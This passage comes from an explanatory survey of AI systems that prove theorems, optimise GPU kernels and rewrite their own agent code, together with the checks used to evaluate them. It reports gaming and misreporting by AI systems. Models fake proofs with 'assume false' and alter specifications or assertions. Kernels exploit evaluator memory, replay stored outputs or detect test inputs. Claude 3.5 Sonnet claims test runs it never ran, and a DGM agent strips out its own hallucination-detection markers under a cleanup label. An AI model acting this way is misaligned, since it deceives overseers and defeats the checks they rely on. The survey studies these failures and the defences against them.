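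*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes how three AI systems worked in turn on a mathematical problem. AlphaEvolve found constructions that worked for many primes p. Deep Think, a Google DeepMind system that reasons in ordinary mathematical language, derived formulas for their sizes and wrote proofs, and the team compared the formulas with the actual sizes for several primes. In one instance, AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, then turned Deep Think's proof into one that Lean could check.

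One of the three-dimensional constructions has at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points whenever p is one more than a multiple of 4. For p = 5, that is 53 of the grid's 125 points. The best earlier bound had the same two leading terms, so the improvement is slight. The value of the Lean proof is that it covers every such prime, whereas the team's numerical comparison covered only the primes it tried.

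In four dimensions, the last step failed. Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, which could manage only fairly simple proofs for which Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, already contained everything that each step needed. The numerical comparison was also impossible, because the formula for the size included an error term whose exact value was unknown. The team had to check the proof by hand, and did so again in five dimensions. Lean would have checked a formal proof in either case, but nobody had one, so the pipeline could move only as fast as people could check the proofs.

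### Partial credit and integrity audits

Training can make models better at writing proofs that a checker accepts. Ma and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make high-scoring behavior more common, and took the reward from proof checkers instead of test suites. This raised two difficulties. A pass-or-fail reward gives the model nothing to learn from if every attempt at a hard program fails. A model can also get a bad program accepted by adding a line such as `assume false`, which lets Dafny prove anything.

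For partial credit, Ma and colleagues measure how many proof obligations a candidate meets. They sort the obligations into categories, such as conditions on the result and safety conditions (for example, that the program never reads past the end of an array). If a task has N_c obligations in category c and the candidate fails e_c of them, its partial score is

Ω = Σ w_c · max(0, N_c − e_c)/N_c ÷ Σ w_c

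where w_c is the category's weight. When the model has to write both the code and its proof, conditions on the result have weight 1 and safety conditions 0.5. A candidate that fails one of four conditions on the result and meets both of two safety conditions gets (0.75 + 0.5)/1.5, or about 0.83. The researchers fix the counts N_c before the model starts, so it cannot raise its score by setting itself trivial obligations and meeting them.

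An integrity audit then checks for cheating by comparing the candidate's specification with the original and searching for commands that make the proof checker accept an obligation without proof. A complete proof that passes the audit receives a bonus of 2. The penalty is 1 for an altered specification and 3 for an unproved assumption.

| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification intact | 2 to 3 |
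| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Unproved assumption | −2 or lower |

Ma and colleagues say that submitting nothing should score higher than any dishonest attempt, but by their own numbers a candidate that alters the specification scores higher than no submission. This probably does little harm, since an honest attempt always scores at least as well as one that alters the specification.

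In *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering*, Shanmuganathan, Richter and Wehrheim (2026) had coding agents prepare C programs for an automatic checker other than Lean or Dafny. Some agents tried to change the developers' assertions, which were the properties the checker was supposed to verify. Restricting the agents' access to the project reduced the problem.

With the audit in place, a 35-billion-parameter model improved from 66.1% to 93.5% on held-out programs from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs. On SWE-Proof, it improved from 56.3% to 100%. SWE-Proof's tasks come from bug reports in real Python projects, and its proof checker is Nagini, which checks Python programs roughly as Dafny checks programs in its own language. Most of the gain on DafnyBench seems to come from partial credit, because an otherwise matching run with a pass-or-fail reward reached only 71.0%.

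These scores are probably somewhat too high, because Ma and colleagues saved the model at many points during training and reported whichever version did best on the held-out programs. HumanEval-Verus is a fairer test, since its programming language and proof checker played no part in training. The model's success rate there rose from 17.2% to 36.6%, a clear gain, though much lower than its scores on the held-out programs.

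SWE-Proof also shows that a model can produce a valid proof and still fail to repair the software. In the basic setup, the model writes a small Python program that captures the behavior the bug report calls for, and proves that program correct. In a further experiment, the model had to repair the project itself as well. After training, it produced a complete proof in up to 88.1% of cases, but at best 72.5% of its repairs passed the project's own tests. The proof covers only the small program, not the repair.

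### Lean agents that change their own benchmark

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, kept the model's weights fixed and let agents rewrite their own scaffold. An agent could change its prompts, its tools and its whole method of writing proofs, but not Lean or the scoring code. The scoring code rechecked every proof in Lean instead of relying on the agent's claims of success. It also rejected proofs containing `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and blocked attempts to substitute a different theorem.

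The benchmark changed as the agents improved. The first agent solved almost none of the hardest problems, so nearly every change would have scored zero on a hard benchmark, while an easy one would soon have stopped separating good agents from better ones. Li and colleagues started with 76 mostly easier problems. Whenever the best agent solved more than 30% of the benchmark, the system replaced up to six problems that every agent in that generation had solved. If the best agent had solved at least 70% of the problems at the current level of difficulty, the replacements came from the next level. Otherwise, they came from the same level.

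The best agent was then also run on the new benchmark to keep scores comparable. If it solved 38 problems on the old version and 32 on the new one, later scores would be multiplied by 38/32, or about 1.19.

After 15 generations with a changing benchmark, the best agent solved 45.1% of 244 held-out problems, compared with 12.7% for the first agent. In a second run with a fixed benchmark, the best agent reached 32.0%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the changing benchmark, but the evidence is weak. They ran each version only once and gave the held-out test to nine agents from the changing-benchmark run but only two from the other. One of the nine, from generation 2, already solved 38.9%, when the benchmark was only about 11% harder than at the start. About half of the final lead therefore appeared before the benchmark had changed much.

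The methods that survived were simple. The agent wrote a whole proof, ran it through Lean, and used the error messages to repair it. It also learned to check that the theorems it cited existed in Mathlib, because the language model often invented them. Some agents tried splitting a theorem into smaller ones, but they could rarely combine the results into a proof of the original, and the evaluator gave no credit for an unfinished proof. Partial credit like that used by Ma and colleagues might have helped this approach survive. Agents with carefully hand-designed methods still do much better. Goedel-Architect, for example, solves 99.2% of the same test problems, although with a different language model.

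Several successful agents also came to use `native_decide`, a Lean command that proves a statement by compiling and running a program. A proof that uses it depends on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, so this shortcut made the evaluator somewhat less secure, even though none of the agents could edit the evaluator.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results, or about 156 of the 372, came with a complete Lean proof.

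The other 58% rest on written arguments, and OpenAI acknowledged that some might contain errors. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day and also revised 14 others. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and affected two related papers. Errors can spread because the manuscripts build on one another. One claims that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its proof depends on two other results from the release. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues described both as unconfirmed.

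For the 42%, the main remaining doubt is whether the Lean statement matches the original problem. Leech and colleagues report that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed this for the release. The match should be easy to confirm for one of the most important results, a new theorem that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The theorem's statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, so there is little room for a mistake. Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the Lean check.

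A valid Lean proof does not guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, as a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two do not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says the model may have found two different proofs. The theorem may therefore be true and proved, even though the argument in the paper, which mathematicians are trying to read, has not been checked by machine.

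Lean also cannot check whether a result is new. After an earlier OpenAI release, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

Human understanding has fallen far behind the proofs. The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, was fairly sure of the proof because it had passed Lean, but wrote that almost nobody had yet understood any of the new proofs. On 26 October, OpenAI announced further results, including a disproof of another central conjecture in computer science. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026) reports that the disproof was in Lean a day after the model produced it, but had not yet been independently reviewed.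 OpenAI withheld a third result, a 1,147-page proof about the mathematical foundations of particle physics, until a committee of five physicists could satisfy itself that it was correct.

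## GPU kernels: automated tests of correctness and speed

Lean and Dafny can show that a program is correct but not that it is fast, and GPU kernels are written for speed. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does thousands of small calculations at once, and a GPU kernel is a program that carries out one operation on it, such as multiplying two matrices. GPU kernels are unrelated to Lean's kernel.

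Most AI researchers write their models in PyTorch, a software library with ready-made kernels for common operations. Specialists can often write faster ones in CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs. One common technique, fusion, merges several operations into one kernel. To add two arrays and replace every negative sum with zero, PyTorch normally runs two kernels. One reads both arrays and writes their sum to memory, and the other reads the sum and writes the result. Together they make five passes over memory, whereas a fused kernel needs three. If memory traffic limits the speed, the fused kernel is about 1.7 times as fast.

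Training repeats the same operations an enormous number of times, so faster kernels make it cheaper. Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, predicted that the savings would compound as smarter systems designed still better kernels. How much a kernel can contribute depends on how much of the running time it takes up. By Amdahl's law,

overall speedup = 1 / ( (1 − f) + f/s )

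where f is the kernel's share of the original running time and s is the kernel's own speedup. A small f is why AlphaEvolve's much faster kernel took only 1% off Gemini's training time.

Kernel writing looks ideal for automation. The existing PyTorch code gives the right answer for any input, so nobody has to write a specification. The evaluator only has to compare the kernel's output with the PyTorch code's and time the run.

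### How an evaluator tests a kernel

The evaluator first compiles the candidate kernel and rejects it if that fails. Compiling takes at least a minute per kernel, according to *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025).

The evaluator then runs the candidate kernel and the PyTorch code on the same random inputs and checks that their outputs agree within a small tolerance. The outputs rarely agree exactly, because computers round the results of arithmetic. In the 32-bit format that GPUs often use, 10⁸ + 1 rounds to 10⁸, so (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0 while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. A kernel that adds numbers in a different order from PyTorch can therefore give a slightly different answer without being wrong. Lange and colleagues allowed differences of up to 10⁻⁵.

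The tolerance can also let incorrect kernels pass. If the correct outputs are all around 10⁻⁶, a kernel that returns only zeros is well within a tolerance of 10⁻⁵. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, found problems in about 40 of the 250 tasks in KernelBench, the standard benchmark for kernels written by language models. Some tasks had outputs this small, and others had outputs that barely changed between random inputs.

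The evaluator times the kernel last. It runs the kernel a few times without recording anything, because the first runs include one-off delays such as loading the code. It then times many runs and averages the results. The main processor hands work to the GPU and carries on immediately, so the evaluator must wait for the GPU to finish before it stops the clock. For small kernels, the handover can take longer than the calculation. If the handover takes 10 microseconds and the kernel takes 2, doubling the kernel's speed lowers the measured time only from 12 microseconds to 11, an apparent speedup of 1.09 times.

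The score is the baseline's time divided by the candidate's, so it depends as much on the baseline as on the candidate. One KernelBench task multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one. A general method for N × N matrices needs N³ multiplications, but when one matrix is diagonal, nearly all of them involve a zero, and a kernel that skips the zeros needs only N². The speedup can be huge and real, but a programmer could get much of it by rewriting one line of PyTorch.

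### Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models translated PyTorch code into CUDA kernels and then evolved faster versions. At each step, the models received up to five correct kernels from earlier steps, ordered from slowest to fastest, and proposed new ones. They also received successful kernels for related tasks from an archive.

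Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported in *The AI CUDA Engineer* that their system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks. The median speedup was 1.52 on those tasks and 1.34 on all 250. On whole neural networks, the median kernel was slower than code from PyTorch's own compiler, with a speedup of 0.92. But the company's publicity emphasized speedups of 10 to 100, and their project page listed a speedup of 381 for one operation.

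Outsiders who tested the kernels could not confirm the speedups. Within days, Sakana AI published a correction, which *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reproduces. The system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. It could also exploit flaws in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologized, tightened the evaluator and promised to revise the paper.

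The memory exploit was possible because the candidate kernel was not isolated from the check, so it could interfere with the check and pass without doing the calculation. Sakana AI had already found and discarded some kernels that reused the results of an earlier PyTorch run, but it missed the memory exploit. Such misses are common when developers block exploits one at a time.

A few fake results can greatly inflate the average and maximum speedup while barely changing the median. If 99 genuine kernels have a speedup of 1.5 and one fake has a speedup of 100, the median is still 1.5, but the average rises to about 2.5 and the maximum is 100. The median that Sakana AI originally reported was probably much closer to the truth than the figures it publicized.

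In the revised paper by Lange, Sun and colleagues, a newer version of the system achieved an average speedup of 3.13x on 200 KernelBench tasks, but only 1.49x after the team removed the flawed tasks.

The team also built a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, which varies the inputs and starting conditions, measures time in several ways and uses tasks from real neural networks. It also tests the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the model's weights during training. On this benchmark, the best kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch in the forward pass, with smaller gains in the backward pass. Some kernels were faster only at the input sizes used in the search. Their speedups at those sizes were real, but their scores overstated how useful they were.

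Because compiling and testing are slow, language models first read the candidates and chose four out of every eight to run on a GPU. These learned evaluators were right only 73% to 82% of the time when tuned. That is accurate enough for a filter because the kernels it selects are still tested, so its mistakes can't get a bad kernel accepted, though they can discard a good one. For forward-pass kernels, the filter raised the share that were valid from 55–70% to 80–85%.

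### Later exploits and defenses

Stricter benchmarks did not end the problem. In early runs described in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), some kernels appeared more than 1,000 times as fast as the baseline because they could return stored outputs after the first run and still pass the correctness checks. *JustGoal* (2026) cites a kernel by GPT-5.5 that had an apparent 374-fold speedup but skipped the real computation when it detected input sizes used in the tests.

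Similar exploits have appeared during training. *Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, reports that a small model often just called PyTorch's own code. When the model could not write a correct kernel, these fakes were probably the only attempts that earned a reward, so training made them more common. The researchers switched to a stronger model and gave no reward to any answer that used PyTorch's functions.

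Developers mainly defend against cheating by instructing agents not to do it and by building safeguards into the test system. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* added rules against cheating to every agent's initial prompt. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a system that gives similar instructions but also inspects the code before compiling it, rejecting candidates that alter the timing code or leave the whole operation to PyTorch. Some candidates had tried to change numerical settings that the PyTorch baseline also uses, so the system restores those settings before it times the baseline. Inspection and isolation seem safer to rely on than instructions, since they still work when an agent ignores its instructions.

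### Kernels that do not speed up training

A kernel that passes all the checks without exploiting flaws in them may still be useless in practice. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, researchers at the company Weco AI tested how often this happens. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) later reprinted the paper in *SpecBench*.

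Their agents worked on 43 KernelBench tasks and saw only a public score, the speed of the kernel on its own. The researchers then put each kernel into a complete model and measured training speed as the held-out test. They counted a result as reward hacking if the kernel was faster on its own but did not speed up training, or if the held-out test failed. The agents also wrote programs for 10 scheduling, packing and similar problems from ALE-Bench, where the public score used a few test cases and the held-out score used the full set.

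The study used three models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, in five configurations. Each combination of model, configuration and task had three runs of 100 steps, for a total of 2,385 runs. Overall, 73.8% of the kernel results and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench results counted as reward hacking. Every model did it, and in the basic configuration the rates on kernels ranged from 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex to 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5.

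Longer searches made the public score more misleading. The share of kernel tasks with a public gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the early steps find most of the real improvements and later steps increasingly select exploits.

This study's definition of reward hacking is very broad and probably includes some good kernels. If an operation takes up 5% of the training time and an agent makes it 1.2 times as fast, training becomes only 0.8% faster by Amdahl's law, and ordinary variation between runs could easily hide that. Other kernels may fail because they work on their own but not as part of a model. When Zhao and colleagues inspected larger programs for *SpecBench*, they found few deliberate exploits and many features that worked separately but not together. The 73.8% is therefore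 better evidence of how often the public test gives misleading results than of how often agents cheat. A loop that uses that test to choose kernels has this problem whether or not agents cheat.

The other four configurations added retrospection, in which the model reviewed its search history and judged whether it had been exploiting the benchmark. If it concluded that it had, later prompts included a warning, but the score did not change. In three configurations, the review happened with a fixed probability after each step, and in the fourth it happened after every new best score.

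| Retrospection | Hacking rate, kernels | Hacking rate, ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| 10% chance per step | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| 15% chance per step | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| 20% chance per step | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

A 15% chance of review helped with kernels but 10% and 20% did not, for no obvious reason, so that result may be a quirk of these runs. Reviewing each new best score makes more sense, and it reduced hacking by 19 points on kernels. But it increased hacking by 21 points on ALE-Bench, so it can't be relied on for a new kind of task.

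Hacking does not always increase with more selection. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) used a similar test on a series of agents that had rewritten their own scaffolds. Later agents hacked less often on kernels, although the benchmark that selected them contained no kernel tasks and did not measure hacking. The comparison covers only 38 combinations of kernel and training setup and does not identify which rewrites reduced hacking.

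### Results from 2026

Agents can now write competitive kernels without human-written code. A University of Washington team won first place in one of the fully automated categories of a contest at the MLSys 2026 conference. Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026*, say that coding agents wrote every line of the kernels in all three of the team's winning entries. Kundu, Stoffelen and colleagues (2026), in *KernelArc*, report that as of 20 August 2026 their agents ranked first on every task in a representative selection from another benchmark, SOL-ExecBench.

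Typical gains over PyTorch are still far below the claims of February 2025. PyTorch's *KernelAgent* solves all 250 KernelBench tasks correctly, and its kernels for the 100 simplest tasks are on average 1.56 times as fast as a PyTorch baseline.

People still contribute to kernel optimization, although it is unclear exactly how. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) cites a report that agents with human help beat fully autonomous agents on every kernel in the MLSys contest, but the report did not isolate the effect of that help. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, people designed the evaluation and enforced the rules against cheating. They intervened in the search only when progress stopped, usually by suggesting a bolder strategy or supplying a reference the agents had failed to find.

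### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic uses a related test to track how well its models can speed up AI research. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52× in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

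Anthropic warns against reading the 52 as a real-world training speedup, because the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. Code that experts have already optimized would leave much less room for improvement. The comparison between models is more informative, since they all started from the same code. The comparison with people is less clear, because the human figure is for at most a day's work and someone with a week might get well beyond 4.

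Even if the same speedup applied to all training code, research as a whole would speed up much less. Suppose running training code takes half of a research project's time. By Amdahl's law, making the code 3 times as fast makes the project 1.5 times as fast. Making it 52 times as fast raises that only to 1.96, and no speedup of the code could raise it above 2. Researchers could use the saved time to run more experiments, but someone would still have to choose them and interpret the results. Human code review has already become a similar bottleneck in Anthropic's own engineering as Claude writes more of the code.

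## The Darwin Gödel Machine: coding agents selected by benchmark scores

In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, a coding agent edits its own source code, whereas an agent that optimizes a kernel stays unchanged. The DGM evaluates each edited agent by its score on a coding benchmark, in place of the proof of improvement that a Gödel machine would need.

A run starts with one simple agent, which consists of a language model and a small Python program. The program gives the model two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. DGM can change anything in this program, including the tools, the prompts and the order of the steps. The language model, the benchmark, and the procedure that selects parents and maintains the archive stay fixed.

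### One iteration

DGM first picks a parent from the archive, favoring agents that score well and have few children. An agent that solves a fraction α of its tasks and has n working children gets the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the total weight of all the agents. An agent that scores 50% and has four children has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that scores 40% and has no children has a weight of about 0.27, so DGM is nearly three times as likely to pick it. Only agents with a perfect score have no chance at all.

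Another language model, OpenAI's o1, then diagnoses the parent's weaknesses from its code and the stored log of a task it failed, and proposes one general improvement as a feature request. The parent carries out the request by editing a copy of its own code. DGM tests the new agent on the benchmark and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. A low-scoring agent can still enter the archive, but it is less likely to become a parent.

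The diagnosis step could leak test answers into the agent's code. The agent never sees the benchmark's private tests, but o1 does, and it could include the answers in its feature request. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this in the logs or the edits. Withholding the tests from o1 would have been safer but might have made its diagnoses worse.

### Staged evaluation

DGM's main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real Python projects. People had screened the tasks for solvability, but later audits still found flaws in the benchmark. Running an agent on 60 of these tasks cost about $350, so DGM tested each agent in stages and spent more on the promising ones.

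| Total tasks | Agents tested | Cost per agent | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | All new agents | About $60 | 15 points |
| 60 | Those that can still edit code | About $350 | 6 points |
| 200 | Those above 40% and in the archive's top two | About $1,200 | 3.5 points |

The last column is the standard error for an agent that solves 40% of tasks. The first stage saved a lot of money because only 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code. Testing 80 agents on 200 tasks each would have cost about $93,000, but the whole run cost about $22,000.

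Testing agents on fewer tasks makes their scores noisier, which also biases the choice of the best agent towards those that got lucky. If 40 agents all had a true success rate of 40% and their random errors were independent, the highest score on 60 tasks would be about 54%. The real bias is smaller because the agents attempt the same tasks and tend to fail on the same hard ones, but the top score in an archive is still likely to be too high. Retesting the leaders on 140 more tasks reduces the problem.

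Noise also makes it easy to miss good agents. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in six languages, an agent was tested on 50 more tasks only if it solved more than 40% of the first 10, meaning at least five. DGM's best agent eventually scored 38%. An agent with that true success rate would solve at least five of ten typical tasks only about a third of the time.

### Results of the 80-iteration runs

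Over 80 iterations, which took about two weeks, the best agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On the Polyglot tasks used in the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, and on the full Polyglot benchmark it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These results are now dated, since the SWE-bench agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and the Polyglot agents ran on o3-mini.

The starting agent did equally well on the small and full Polyglot sets, so the small set was not easier for it. But the gain was 24 points on the small set and 16.5 on the full one, so about a third of the small-set gain probably came from selecting agents on those particular tasks. The SWE-bench figure may have a similar bias, because it comes from tasks that DGM used in the search.

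Most of the improvements were practical. The agents learned to view part of a file, replace a single passage, make several attempts at a task, and use a language model to choose the best one.

Zhang and colleagues compared DGM with three reduced versions:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
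| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the version where the starting agent makes every edit, agents still improve but never use their improved skills on their own code. This version gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full DGM, so self-reference accounts for at most about a third of the gain. Removing the archive reduced the gain far more. The Polyglot differences are unlikely to be due to chance, since three full DGM runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs for SWE-bench.

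In transfer tests, the evolved scaffolds also raised scores with other models and on another benchmark. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the starting scaffold solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%. The scaffold evolved only on SWE-bench also raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%. An agent evolved only on Python tasks did about as well in other languages as one evolved on tasks in all the languages.

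Other transfers were much weaker. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. It added just over one point on Polyglot when Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet replaced o3-mini. Zhang and colleagues count those two results as evidence of generality, but differences that small could easily be noise. The scaffold may mostly have compensated for weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models did not share.

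### What the archive preserves

The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors, created at iterations 4 and 56, that scored worse than their parents. A loop that kept only improvements would have discarded both. Some such drops may be random error, in which case the archive keeps good agents that scored badly by chance. Others may be real, but an edit that lowers the score can still make a later improvement possible.

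The archive also lets DGM try the same idea more than once. Several agents tried to replace the original editing tool, which could only overwrite whole files. One added a complicated system for editing by line and by token. Agent 24's version replaced a passage only if its exact text occurred once in the file, and many later agents descended from agent 24.

The archive records each agent's parent, code changes and test results, so researchers can trace a behavior to the edit that introduced it and restart from an earlier agent. Somebody still has to read the edits, because an agent with a bad edit can still score highly.

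### Removing the markers for false claims

Zhang and colleagues encountered such an edit when they used DGM to reduce false claims that tests had been run. In long sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and its supposed output without running the command. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect this, the agent's program added special markers to the record whenever a tool actually ran. When the model made up a tool call, it tended to imitate the record, including the markers, so a marker in the model's own text indicated a false claim. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks and could score up to 1 for avoiding detected false claims, or up to 2 if it also used tools in every model call.

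The run lasted 150 iterations. Agent 96 scored 1.67 with a partial but genuine solution. Agent 114 got a perfect 2.0 after only two edits in its lineage. One of those edits removed the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The false claims continued, but the detector could not detect them without the markers.

Comments in the edit describe it as a move to a "structured format", so it could pass for routine cleanup. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detection code from the agent and found that this made such hacks less frequent. But the code that wrote the markers was still part of the agent, so a candidate could disable its own evaluator. Recording tool use from outside the agent's editable code would have prevented this.

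### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

Even a benchmark score earned without cheating may be a poor guide to which agent should be the next parent, because an agent that is good at repairing other people's software can still be bad at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing the estimates for each agent that guided each search with the best score among that agent's descendants. For DGM, the correlation was only 0.285 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.383 on Polyglot, with each estimate weighted by the number of tests behind it.

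Their alternative, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants. If these agents together have S successes and F failures, the estimate of the original agent's promise is

promise = S / (S + F)

Suppose that two agents each have two children and that every agent has attempted ten tasks.

| | Own result | Children's results | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|
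| Agent A | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10, 3 of 10 | 12 of 30 = 40% |
| Agent B | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10, 8 of 10 | 18 of 30 = 60% |

A is the better parent by its own score, but B is better by the pooled results. Because 30 results leave some doubt, HGM draws a random value for each agent from the range that its results make plausible, then picks the agent with the highest draw. Early in a run, this would favor B about 94% of the time. A new agent has no descendants, so its pooled result is just its own score, and pooling adds information only as the family grows.

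The pooled estimates had a weighted correlation of 0.778 with descendants' success on SWE-bench and 0.626 on Polyglot. The unweighted SWE-bench correlation was 0.512, not far above DGM's 0.406, so the size of the advantage on that benchmark depends on the weighting.

HGM also chooses each test separately instead of testing agents in fixed stages. DGM may run 50 more tests on a new agent that has failed nine tasks in a row, while HGM can go back to an older, more promising agent. HGM creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests, this allows about 55 agents, compared with only 13 if each agent were tested 60 times.

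With the same starting agent, models and limit of 800 tests, HGM's best agent solved 56.7% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks and DGM's solved 53.3%. This two-task difference is weak evidence that HGM's agent is better. The difference in computing time is much clearer. HGM used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench, compared with 1,231 for DGM, and 347 on Polyglot, compared with 2,385. Part of this reduction comes from running tests and edits in parallel, not from the pooled measure.

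A longer run of 8,000 tests raised the score on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the agent on tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark, excluding any used in the search. It solved 40.1% of them, compared with 34.8% for its starting agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent using the same model. The agent improved less on these unseen tasks than on the search tasks.

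### Hyperagents and tasks other than coding

DGM assumes that coding skill is useful for self-improvement. An agent that gets better at repairing software should also get better at editing its own code, but an agent that gets better at writing poetry might not. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. A hyperagent is one program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the program. The meta agent can also edit itself, so the method of improvement can change even when the task is unrelated to coding. The main experiments kept the language model, the evaluation and parent selection fixed.

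On full Polyglot, the hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to DGM's. The researchers also tried two other tasks, with five runs of 100 iterations for each method. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a paper, and the evaluator compares its answer with the real decision. In robotics, the agent writes a reward function, and the evaluator uses it to train a simulated four-legged robot and scores the resulting behavior. During the search, the robot had to walk forward. In the held-out test, the agent had to write a reward function that would make the robot raise its torso as high as possible, which calls for jumping.

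| Method | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

These are median scores on held-out tests. The starting agent scored zero in paper review only because it answered in the wrong format, so the rise to 0.710 greatly overstates what the agents learned about judging papers. An existing hand-built reviewer, which scored 0.630, is a fairer comparison. The hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted DGM was not statistically significant on either task, but the result is still useful because they reached that level without anyone adapting the improvement method. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with past decisions is weak evidence that an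 agent can write a good review.

The meta agents added features such as a lasting memory and a record of past performance. To test whether these features were useful elsewhere, the researchers moved meta agents from the review and robotics runs to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The meta agents were frozen and created new task agents for 50 iterations. The transferred meta agents produced substantial improvements, while the original meta agent typically produced none. This is evidence that a loop can learn a general skill of improving agents. It does not show that improvement speeds up over time, and the researchers don't claim that it does.

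### Self-improvement without benchmark scores

In all these systems, most of the effort goes into running agents through benchmarks. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, November 2026) describes ELITE, a system that uses no benchmark results while it evolves.

In each generation, a language model reads the agent's source code and proposes seven improvements. The agent implements each one in a separate copy of itself. Automatic checks reject copies that fail to compile, lack a required interface or change forbidden files. The agent then compares the surviving edits, looks for ones that work well together, and combines them in a single new version. This version replaces its parent only if it passes stricter checks, which include a brief trial of its tools and main program.

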